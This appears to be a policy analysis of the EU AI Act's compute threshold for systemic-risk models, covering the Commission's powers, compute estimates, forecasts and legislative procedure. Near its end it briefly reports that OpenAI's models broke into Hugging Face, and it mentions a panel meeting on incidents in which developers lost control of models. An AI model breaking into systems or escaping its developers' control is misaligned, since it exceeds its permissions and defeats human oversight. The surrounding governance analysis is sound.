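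The Commission would find it harder to use benchmarks to exempt models from the presumption. It might try to require both 10^25 FLOP and a high benchmark score before the presumption applies, which would exempt large but mediocre models. This would change the structure of the presumption as well as the number in it. The Commission could avoid this problem by raising the FLOP figure and using benchmarks to include capable models below it.

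### Can anyone make the Commission act?

Governments and experts have pressed for an update. *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in February 2025 that the search for alternative criteria had already begun. The French government asked in 2025 for an urgent revision of the threshold, criteria and indicators, according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. Germany wanted a higher threshold. The Commission planned to tell member states its intentions at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law (MLex).

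Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that developers had probably trained many models above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that less compute could also produce frontier capabilities. But in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. The threshold was unchanged in the version of the Act in force on 27 July 2026.

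Article 51(3) says that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary", and "shall" suggests a duty. Under Article 265 TFEU, a member state or EU institution can sue the Commission for failure to act if it has first called on the Commission to act and the Commission has not defined its position within two months. Companies and campaign groups are unlikely to obtain a general rule this way, because private parties can complain only about an act that the institution should have addressed to them, or one that concerns them in a similarly direct way.

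The closest precedent is *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), a case Sweden won over hormone-disrupting chemicals. The EU's law on biocides required the Commission to adopt delegated acts with scientific criteria for these chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it first needed to assess the impact of the criteria. The General Court rejected this argument in December 2015, finding that the Commission had a clear, precise and unconditional duty and that an impact assessment could not excuse it from the deadline.

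Article 51(3) is conditional and less clear. It has no deadline, and the Commission has to judge when a change is necessary. Legislators could have added a deadline when they reopened the Act in 2026. The omnibus sets one for the Commission's delegated acts on high-risk products, which are due by 2 August 2027, but not for Article 51(3). A court would probably let the Commission wait unless its assessment was plainly wrong.

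A government would have its best chance if the Commission had concluded in writing that 10^25 FLOP no longer reflected the state of the art and then did nothing for a year or two. Regnier said only that the threshold should be adjusted over time, as the recital also says, and not that an adjustment was already due.

Even if the Court finds that the Commission has failed to act, the Commission still decides what to adopt, so winning the case would not settle the new figure. Sweden waited more than twenty months after the judgment for the chemicals criteria, which arrived in September 2017, nearly four years late.

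In the Swedish case, the General Court also held that the Commission had to set the criteria objectively, on scientific grounds, and could not let economic considerations reopen the balance that legislators had already struck. Article 51(3) likewise allows changes so that the thresholds reflect the state of the art. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to ease the burden on their own companies. If the Commission raised it for that reason, its legal case would be weaker than if it could show that models just above 10^25 FLOP were no longer among the most advanced.

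### How objections have fared

Parliament and the Council have blocked only a few of the many hundreds of delegated acts the Commission has adopted since 2009. Two well-known disputes show why, although they do not establish how often objections succeed.

The first concerned gas and nuclear power. In March 2022 the Commission adopted a delegated act that added certain gas and nuclear activities to the EU taxonomy, a classification of environmentally sustainable investments. Critics called this greenwashing, and the two parliamentary committees responsible recommended that Parliament object. On 6 July 2022, 278 members voted to object, 328 voted against and 33 abstained. An objection needed 353 votes at the time, so it would have failed even if everyone who abstained had supported it.

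The taxonomy act has applied since January 2023. Austria challenged it in court, arguing among other things that the Commission had exceeded its powers, but the General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. The act survived both the vote and the lawsuit even though it split governments and political groups and drew large public campaigns. A new compute threshold is likely to be far less controversial.

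The Council stopped a delegated act in 2019. The Commission had adopted technical rules for connected cars, which exchange warnings with each other and with roadside equipment. The rules favoured a short-range technology based on Wi-Fi over one based on mobile networks and 5G. Carmakers and telecoms companies were on both sides. Parliament rejected an objection in April, but 21 of the 28 member states, including France, Germany and Italy, opposed the rules at a meeting of ambassadors in July. The Council then formally objected, and the rules never took effect.

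The disputes over connected cars and compute both involve a technical choice that may become outdated quickly and a fear that EU rules will favour some companies over others. Governments were able to act in the car dispute because the largest of them agreed. France and Germany have both wanted a higher compute threshold, so the Council would be unlikely to stop an increase, though it might be more willing to stop a reduction.

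Other successful objections had very broad support. In September 2016 Parliament rejected rules on information sheets for retail investors by 602 votes to 4. In March 2019 the Council unanimously rejected a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Objections seem to succeed when almost everyone dislikes the act, or at least when the dispute doesn't follow the usual party lines. The Commission has usually consulted enough people before adopting an act to avoid such opposition.

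### Guidelines can move the line without moving the threshold

The Commission can revise its guidelines on general-purpose AI models whenever it considers this necessary. It published them in July 2025, about two weeks before Chapter V began to apply. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act and are the source of the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb, but they do not bind the courts.

In April 2025, the Commission consulted on draft guidelines that used 10^22 FLOP of training compute as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. Three months later, it raised the figure tenfold to 10^23 in the final version. It did not need a parliamentary vote or a Council decision to do this, because the figure is part of its interpretation of the Act's definition and not part of the Act.

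The rule for modified models is another example. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one if its changes are large enough. Pinsent Masons reported that under the draft guidelines, a company took on the systemic-risk duties if its modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office believed that no existing modification was that large. The final guidelines compare the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model, and use the fixed figure when the company cannot find out the original model's training compute.

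If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^25. A company that used 1 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt the model would have been above the threshold in the draft but is below it in the final version. The Commission could raise or lower the fraction at any time. Lowering it would bring more European companies under the rules, many of which build on American or Chinese models.

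The guidelines also affect which models cross the compute threshold, because they can specify what counts towards it. Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^24 to generate training data and fine-tune the model. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold, although pre-training alone would not. The Commission could not credibly leave out activities that the recital names. It has more freedom to decide whether to count failed runs, experiments and the generation of data that the developer did not use.

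A company can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about its model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission could therefore also loosen the rules in practice by accepting such arguments more readily from companies whose models are above 10^25 FLOP but well behind the frontier. However, Article 52 requires these cases to be exceptions, and it would be hard to call them that if half of the models above the threshold were exempted this way.

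Guidelines put some pressure on the Commission to be consistent. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. The Commission can still change its guidelines for the future, but it can't easily fine a company for relying on the version in force at the time.

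### The code of practice and the standards that may replace it

The code of practice affects what companies do from day to day more than the guidelines do, but it cannot change which models the duties apply to. In its answers from the drafting period, the European Commission said that a code should not deal with the thresholds and criteria in Article 51.

Under Article 56(8), the AI Office encourages and facilitates the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", in particular as standards emerge. The Act does not set a procedure for this. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the original code, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. A smaller group could in principle handle a revision, but the Commission would still have to assess whether the new version was adequate.

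That assessment limits how far a revision can weaken the code. If a revision dropped external testing of dangerous capabilities altogether, the Commission would struggle to explain how the code still covered the duty to evaluate models to the state of the art. Companies do not have to sign, which loosely limits how strict the code can be. Meta refused to sign the original code in July 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A much stricter version could lose more signatories. The AI Office would then have to examine how each of those companies complies by its own method, which takes more work.

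The Commission can also influence how companies apply the existing text. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8 of the code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study distinguishes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. It interprets the requirements using the usual methods of EU law, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist.

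A study like this creates no new duty, and a company could organise itself differently. But a compliance department preparing for questions from the AI Office will probably read its checklist closely. If officials start using the checklist in their discussions with companies, it could raise expectations without any revision of the code.

Harmonised standards would have more legal weight than the code. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, which is not the case for a company that follows the code. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the standard takes legal effect and displaces the code.

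Moving from the code to a standard could weaken or strengthen the requirements. Standards committees work largely by consensus, and company employees tend to fill many of the seats because they have the time and the technical knowledge, so a standard could be milder than the code, which independent experts wrote. But a standard would also spell out tests precisely and be harder to ignore. If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss their deadline, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications in an implementing act.

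None of this is likely to happen quickly. The Commission's first request for AI standards, made in 2023, concerned high-risk systems, and those standards were so late that legislators cited the delay as a reason for the omnibus. Frontier-model safety has fewer settled methods to write down. The code will probably remain the main reference for several years, so whoever controls its next revision will have considerable influence over the systemic-risk rules.

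### Designating single models

The Commission can also apply stricter rules to individual models by designating them as posing systemic risk, even if they fall below the compute threshold. This takes only a Commission decision, and Parliament and the Council have no power to object to it. The company can ask for a reassessment, and it can also challenge the decision before the General Court, normally within two months.

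This makes designation the quickest way to respond to a capable model that took little compute to train. Regnier mentioned designation and DeepSeek in the same answer. It suits a few unusual cases better than a whole class of models, because the Commission has to assess each model and defend its reasoning. The AI Office's small safety unit could not do that for dozens of models a year.

The scientific panel could do part of the work through its alerts, but it is still new. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel's members first met in person on 23 November 2026. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate a model, but ignoring a reasoned warning from its own experts would be awkward, especially if the model later caused harm.

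## Should the compute threshold be raised, lowered or replaced?

Legislators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when only a handful of models had used that much training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced that month, took about 5 × 10^25. The Commission said at the time that the 10^25 figure captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini, so legislators had set the threshold just below the best models of that winter.

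*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) builds on an estimate that training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. Algorithms have also improved. The threshold therefore catches models that are far behind the best ones and misses some strong models that needed less compute to train. Raising it would exempt more of the weaker models but miss more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would catch more of the efficient models, but also more of the weaker ones.

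### Estimating training compute

For a language model, a simple formula gives the approximate figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains where the six comes from. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only the active ones count.

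The French company Mistral's Large 4, for example, has 49 billion active parameters. The token counts below are invented for illustration:

- With 30 trillion tokens: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.
- With 40 trillion tokens: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

Continued training would take the model over the compute threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, with no particular change in its abilities at that point.

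The formula works well when the parameter and token counts are known. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. But companies often keep those counts secret. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, usually between 20% and 60%. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and 100,000 of them would take about three days.

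Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it reveals less about a model's design and works for any training technique. They also want companies to report both figures so that officials can compare them. The two methods' results can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. That hardly matters for a model at 5 × 10^26, but it could determine whether one at 8.8 × 10^24 crosses the threshold. They suggest that regulators might allow a margin of error.

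### How many models are over the line?

Epoch has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it cannot confidently rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative. We found no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how much training compute has grown since mid-2025.

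Even the older figures are rough. When a developer gives too little information, Epoch often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, but Epoch includes them because their quality and their developers' resources suggest training on that scale.

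Kumar and Manning forecast how the count will grow. They first project the total compute available for AI, which in their median case grows 4.1-fold a year. To get this figure, they combined estimates of 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, giving the lower one three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of training compute.

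They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the growth rate, the share of compute going to the largest model and the split between model sizes. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
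| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning checked their method against past data, its intervals contained every model count from 2020 to 2023. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from those years. Their forecast for the end of 2024 was also close, at 23 models against the 24 in Epoch's data, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to Epoch's estimate.

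The totals could overstate or understate the AI Office's caseload. They include models that companies have since retired, models that nobody offers in the EU, and perhaps image and video generators that do not count as general-purpose. But the underlying database covers only notable models, and the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar numbers for the higher figure of 10^26: about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Erben and colleagues warn that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 by 2026, but their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 models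 to 2,007, which is too wide a range to plan a department around.

All the forecasts do agree on the direction. Any fixed figure will catch more models each year, and the yearly increase will itself grow.

### What each option would do

The table shows which companies would probably enter or leave the systemic-risk class under each option. It uses models with public compute estimates, and developers have since replaced several of these models, so it is a guide to the size of company affected rather than a list of who must comply today.

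| Option | Who would enter or leave |
|---|---|
| Raise to 10^26 FLOP | xAI and Anthropic stay, and probably OpenAI and Google; Mistral leaves, and so do other companies without a larger model |
| Keep 10^25 FLOP | The largest developers stay; Mistral is close to the line; more companies enter each year |
| Lower to 3 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek's V3, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and the Swiss public model Apertus 70B enter |
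| Tie the figure to the largest training run | Only companies close to the frontier stay, and others leave as it moves |
| Add capability tests | Strong models with little training compute enter, whatever their developer's size |
| Add user reach | Popular models enter, even if they are some way behind the frontier |
| Add developer size | Small companies leave, even if their models are strong |

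### Raising the figure to 10^26

Erben and colleagues make the clearest recommendation for a higher threshold, in a study that the Commission paid for. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, as one of six external studies on general-purpose models, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They recommend 10^26 FLOP because the present figure would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close attention.

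The lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, also wants a higher figure. It complained to Euronews (2025) that the omnibus had missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would match the number used in the United States. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and his administration's later export rules used the same figure, but the Trump administration has dropped both. A shared number would save companies some work in deciding which models are covered. The laws would still differ, because California's relies more than the EU's on publishing safety plans and less on a regulator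 that can demand access to a model.

The change would greatly affect who is covered. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list that have a numerical compute estimate, 23 would fall below the new threshold of 10^26. The full list has 33 models from twelve developers, and only xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models on it that exceed or might exceed that threshold. OpenAI and Google are in this group because Epoch could not estimate the compute of some of their models. The other eight developers are Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu, though some of these, such as Meta, may well have trained larger models since.

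Mistral is the only EU company on the list. Epoch estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Large 2, but both estimates are imprecise, so Mistral Large may never have crossed the current threshold of 10^25. If the threshold were 10^26, there would be little doubt that Mistral's models fall below it. Large 4 would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach that level, and even the biggest developers have so far mentioned only dozens of trillions.

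Some companies that modify other people's models would also benefit. The guidelines' fallback limit for modifications is a third of the threshold, so it would rise from about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

#### Would it lighten the regulator's load?

The practical argument for a higher threshold is that the AI Office cannot examine every model. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, that would be roughly one person for every two models above 10^25, or three people for every two models above 10^26. Even with the higher threshold, the workload would be heavy, because a proper evaluation of one frontier model could take several people months.

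However, the office supervises companies as well as models, and a company normally has one safety framework for all its large models. Checking twelve frameworks is much less work than checking 33 models from scratch. The office can also choose where to look first. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI says regulators should focus on the few providers developing the most capable models. They can do that without removing other companies' models from the class, so a company that the office rarely checks still has to test its models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

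Those duties cost money and create paperwork, with no benefit to a company that poses little risk. But the workload argument is about priorities and staffing, so it only partly supports changing the law's scope.

The relief would also be temporary. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are about 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 and 77 above 10^25 by the end of 2026, so raising the threshold tenfold would delay reaching about 80 covered models by two years.

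#### Does an old model stop being dangerous?

Much of the disagreement about the compute threshold depends on whether systemic risk is absolute or relative to the most advanced models. If the point is to monitor those models, a model that was remarkable in 2023 and ordinary in 2026 no longer warrants special duties. The legal test supports this reading. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a presumption that covers a model two generations behind fits it badly.

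If the aim is to control dangerous abilities, a model should not be exempt because it is old. If a model could give a novice real help with making a pathogen, its instructions would be just as useful after a better model was released. This reading also has some support in the Act, which defines systemic risk by reference to actual or foreseeable harm as well as to capabilities.

Erben and colleagues partly address this gap by arguing that society adapts. For example, people fix the software flaws that an older model could find, and use newer models for defence. This is convincing for some cyber risks but much less so for biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch. The researchers also say that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk remains poorly understood, which is a reason to be careful about exempting a large group of models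 because of their age alone.

### Tying the figure to the frontier

A threshold that moved with the largest training run would avoid repeated arguments about a fixed number. Kumar and Manning studied a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend, though the 90% intervals range from 6 to 35. The median is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues consider manageable.

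The rule would set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP if applied to Epoch's list, with Grok-3 as the largest training run. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates would exceed it, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but Mistral would no longer have a model above the threshold.

The main difficulty is that companies do not know how much compute their rivals use. One secret training run could change everyone's obligations, and a developer planning a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP could find out halfway through, or never, that someone else had trained a model twenty times larger. The Commission would have to collect the information and publish a specific threshold in FLOP that companies could plan around.

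Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, with notice of coming changes, since training runs typically take two to six months. For a six-month review, they would allow for compute doubling between reviews. The objection period for delegated acts makes twice-yearly changes hard, because a new figure could be due for replacement soon after it entered into force. A yearly change that allows for the next year's growth looks more realistic.

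### Keeping it for the sake of certainty

The best argument for keeping the 10^25 threshold is that companies can tell whether their models exceed it. A developer can calculate its training compute before training starts, and Erben and colleagues think it would normally know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will exceed the threshold. Few other parts of the systemic-risk rules are as easy to check. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category that mostly stands in for what regulators do not know about these models.

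Companies above the threshold have also started to build compliance teams, write safety frameworks and talk to the AI Office. If the threshold rose tenfold now and the Commission later decided that was too high, some of them would have to start again.

But as training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold reaches companies that legislators did not have in mind in 2023, so the law's effect changes every year without anyone deciding that it should. A published timetable of increases would give companies as much certainty as a fixed figure, and probably more, because few of them can believe that 10^25 will last.

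The present rule also leaves some uncertainty, even though it sets a single number. Erben and colleagues found no standard way to measure cumulative compute across different kinds of model. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters, with specific exceptions. Clear counting rules might matter more than a stable threshold to companies close to it.

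### Lowering it to catch efficient models

The best-known example in the argument for a lower threshold is DeepSeek's V3, which competed with the leading American models when it appeared in December 2024. The Chinese company reported that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. If algorithms keep improving, later models will need even less compute to reach abilities that once required 10^25 FLOP.

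A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have caught DeepSeek's V3. It would also have caught Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, and Meta's Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10^24, neither of which was at the frontier. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a fully open model that Swiss universities released in 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It is hard to see what the public would gain from holding a university project to the same requirements as OpenAI. Mistral Large 4 would cross the lower threshold after about 10 trillion tokens, so a policy aimed at DeepSeek would also cover Mistral, Europe's leading developer.

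The number of models above the threshold rises quickly as the threshold is lowered. In the data Kumar and Manning use, four models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023, and 19 were above 10^24. In May 2025, Epoch estimated that at least 324 models had exceeded 10^23.

This is why Erben and colleagues recommend a higher threshold, even though they accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. They would lower it only as a last resort and use other tools for capable models trained with little compute. The Commission can already designate such a model individually, but someone has to notice it first. A company whose model is below the threshold has little reason to report it unless the company accepts that the model has high-impact capabilities.

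Nobody knows how far the threshold would have to be lowered to account for algorithmic progress. Measuring that progress properly means training large models repeatedly, with one improvement removed each time, which is too expensive for frontier-scale models. Any lower figure would be a guess without such experiments, and Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could fund them.

#### Distillation

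Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, called the teacher, and the small model picks up much of the teacher's ability. Generating text takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a teacher with 200 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of training material, this adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the present threshold. Training the teacher may have taken hundreds of times as much compute.

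One could count the compute used to train a teacher model toward the total for any model distilled from it. That would cover some very capable small models, but also many weak ones, since almost any model may have learned from another model's text. And when a company uses a rival's closed model over the internet, it cannot measure the compute its rival used. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model only if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

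A lower threshold would still leave out some good distilled models, because they can fall far below 10^24 FLOP. Testing such models' capabilities directly would work better.

### Adding tests, users or company size

Compute used after the main training run is another reason to test models directly. Developers now use a good deal of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This is still training, so it counts towards the threshold. But models such as OpenAI's o1 also improve when they spend more time working through a user's problem, and that compute is not part of training. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate o1's training compute from its benchmark scores.

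Erben and colleagues are not quite consistent about how serious the change is. In their summary, they write that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. Later they consider whether companies might keep an old base model and improve it with little extra compute. They say this would defeat compute thresholds entirely, but they find no sign of it so far. Both statements may be true, since the link could have weakened without disappearing. The developers with the strongest models have mostly kept building bigger clusters, which suggests that training compute still matters to them.

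#### Capability tests

The Joint Research Centre (2025) presents its collection, which includes a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a study of safety benchmarks, as groundwork for classifying models under the Act. Capability tests would catch efficient, distilled and heavily post-trained models because they measure a model's abilities regardless of how it acquired them.

Capability tests have weaknesses that compute does not. A company can run them only once it has a model, so they can't give the regulator early notice of a training run. Results depend on how long the model may run on each question and which tools it may use. Developers who want to keep a model out of the systemic-risk class have a reason not to seek its best score, and popular benchmarks become less useful once most good models score close to the maximum.

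Tests therefore work better alongside the threshold than in its place. Compute gives an early and fairly objective warning, and tests can find the models that the threshold misses. Tests can also help check what companies declare. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, because its developer may have used compute more efficiently or reported it inaccurately.

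#### User reach

The number of people who use a model measures a different kind of danger. Röttger and colleagues propose a way to measure reach, and they focus on risks that come from wide use, such as a bias that affects millions of people in the same way. A model can cause this kind of harm without being highly capable.

A model's reach, meaning how many people use it, would be a poor replacement for compute because it is known only after release. A new model with no users may already be able to help with a cyberattack. Users of an open model would also be hard to count, since anyone can download it and run it privately. And because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, reach alone would be a doubtful basis for the extra duties. Reach makes more sense as one factor in designating individual models, where the Act already includes it.

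#### Developer size

A revenue test like California's could protect small companies, such as a start-up that trains one large model and has few customers, without changing the compute threshold. It adds little at 10^26 FLOP, because hardly any small company can afford to train a model that large. It would make more difference at 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch estimates used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, an amount a well-funded start-up can raise.

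Such a company should not necessarily be exempt. A model with dangerous abilities is no safer because its developer has little money, and a small company may have weaker security. Article 51 also classifies models rather than companies, so a general exemption based on revenue would probably need a new law. Lighter reporting requirements for small providers would do less harm than exempting them entirely.

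#### The order of changes

The strongest case is for raising the compute threshold and adding capability tests for the models below it, but the tests should be ready first. If the Commission raised the threshold before then, every model between 10^25 and 10^26 would depend on individual designation, and the AI Office has few people to do that work.

The Commission's priorities for 2026 put the threshold ahead of the designation criteria. It would be odd to finish raising the threshold first, because a higher threshold makes those criteria more important.

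### The dispute of April 2026

On 9 April 2026, four months before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, Bertuzzi wrote for MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the compute threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one. The rules were about to become enforceable with a threshold that reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. He called this an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market, and of how its flexibility would fit with companies' need for predictable rules.

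The pressure had been building since the previous year, from experts as well as governments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, was among those who supported a revision. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), these experts also wanted a mechanism to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets providers argue that a model is an exception, so a new mechanism would help only if it were simpler or open to more companies. It could exempt weak models individually without changing the threshold, but the AI Office would have to review every application.

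Days before enforcement began, the European Commission's text of the Act still set the compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. No later announcement of a new figure has turned up, though a draft could be in preparation.

The scientific panel would be an obvious source of advice. Its tasks include advising on how to classify models, its members have expertise in measuring compute, and Bengio is one of them. Yet the European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no opinion on the threshold. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, but it was about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models do, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves.

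Those subjects make a higher threshold harder to defend in public, even if the technical case is unchanged. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a tenfold increase could easily look like a concession to the industry. OpenAI's most capable models would probably remain in the systemic-risk class. Most of the companies released by the change would be further from the frontier, and the Commission would have to explain why it no longer presumed that their models carried systemic risk.

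## How could a new omnibus reopen the model rules?

An omnibus could rewrite any part of Chapter V, including the Article 55 duties that the Commission cannot change with a delegated act. It would have to go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council can each amend the bill as well as pass or reject it. The Digital Omnibus on AI took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. By then it contained two measures that the Commission had not proposed: a ban on "nudification" systems, which generate sexual images of people without their consent, and a change to machinery law.

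### From proposal to law

Under Article 294 TFEU, the Commission sends a proposal to Parliament and the Council, and each gives it a first reading. If the Council approves the text Parliament adopts, it becomes law. If they disagree, the bill goes to a second reading, with time limits of three or four months, and then to a conciliation committee that has six to eight weeks to find a compromise. The first reading has no time limit, so a bill can stay there for years.

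Most bills now pass at first reading because the institutions negotiate before they vote. Parliament's committees draft a negotiating position, which the full Parliament can confirm or change, and the national ambassadors usually agree on one for the Council. Small teams from both sides then meet the Commission in "trilogues", three-way talks that the treaties do not mention. They compare the three versions line by line and trade concessions across the whole bill. Parliament and the Council then normally vote on the package as it stands, so a member who likes most of it but opposes one article has to decide whether to reject the whole package over that article.

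The Commission has a lot of influence in these talks because, under Article 293 TFEU, the Council can amend a proposal against the Commission's will only if all 27 governments agree. If Parliament and most governments wanted to delete the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models but the Commission objected, a single government could keep the duty in place at first or second reading. The unanimity rule no longer applies in conciliation, so a majority could still delete the duty there, but it would take longer. Usually the Commission accepts the trilogue deal, and a qualified majority is enough.

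The Commission can also withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted on it. In *Council v Commission* (C-409/13), decided in April 2015, the Court of Justice upheld the withdrawal of a proposal on loans to non-EU countries. Parliament and the Council had agreed to decide on each loan themselves, which the Commission said defeated the purpose of its proposal. The Court held that the Commission has no general veto but may withdraw a proposal if an amendment would distort it and prevent it from achieving its aims. The Commission must give convincing reasons for the withdrawal.

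Even the threat of withdrawal can stop negotiations. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the Green Claims Directive, a bill against misleading environmental advertising, shortly before what should have been the final trilogue. It objected to the bill covering very small companies. The bill is now on the Commission's list of withdrawals for 2027, according to a summary by the campaign group Positive Money, *What’s in the European Commission’s 2027 work programme?* (2026). More often the Commission withdraws bills that have lost support, such as an energy tax reform stalled since 2021 (Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026)).

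### The timetable of the Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI passed at first reading. The dates show how quickly the procedure can move when both institutions want a result:

| Date | Step | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal | 0 |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating position | 114 |
| 18 March 2026 | Two parliamentary committees adopt a joint report | 119 |
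| 26 March 2026 | The full Parliament approves its negotiating position | 127 |
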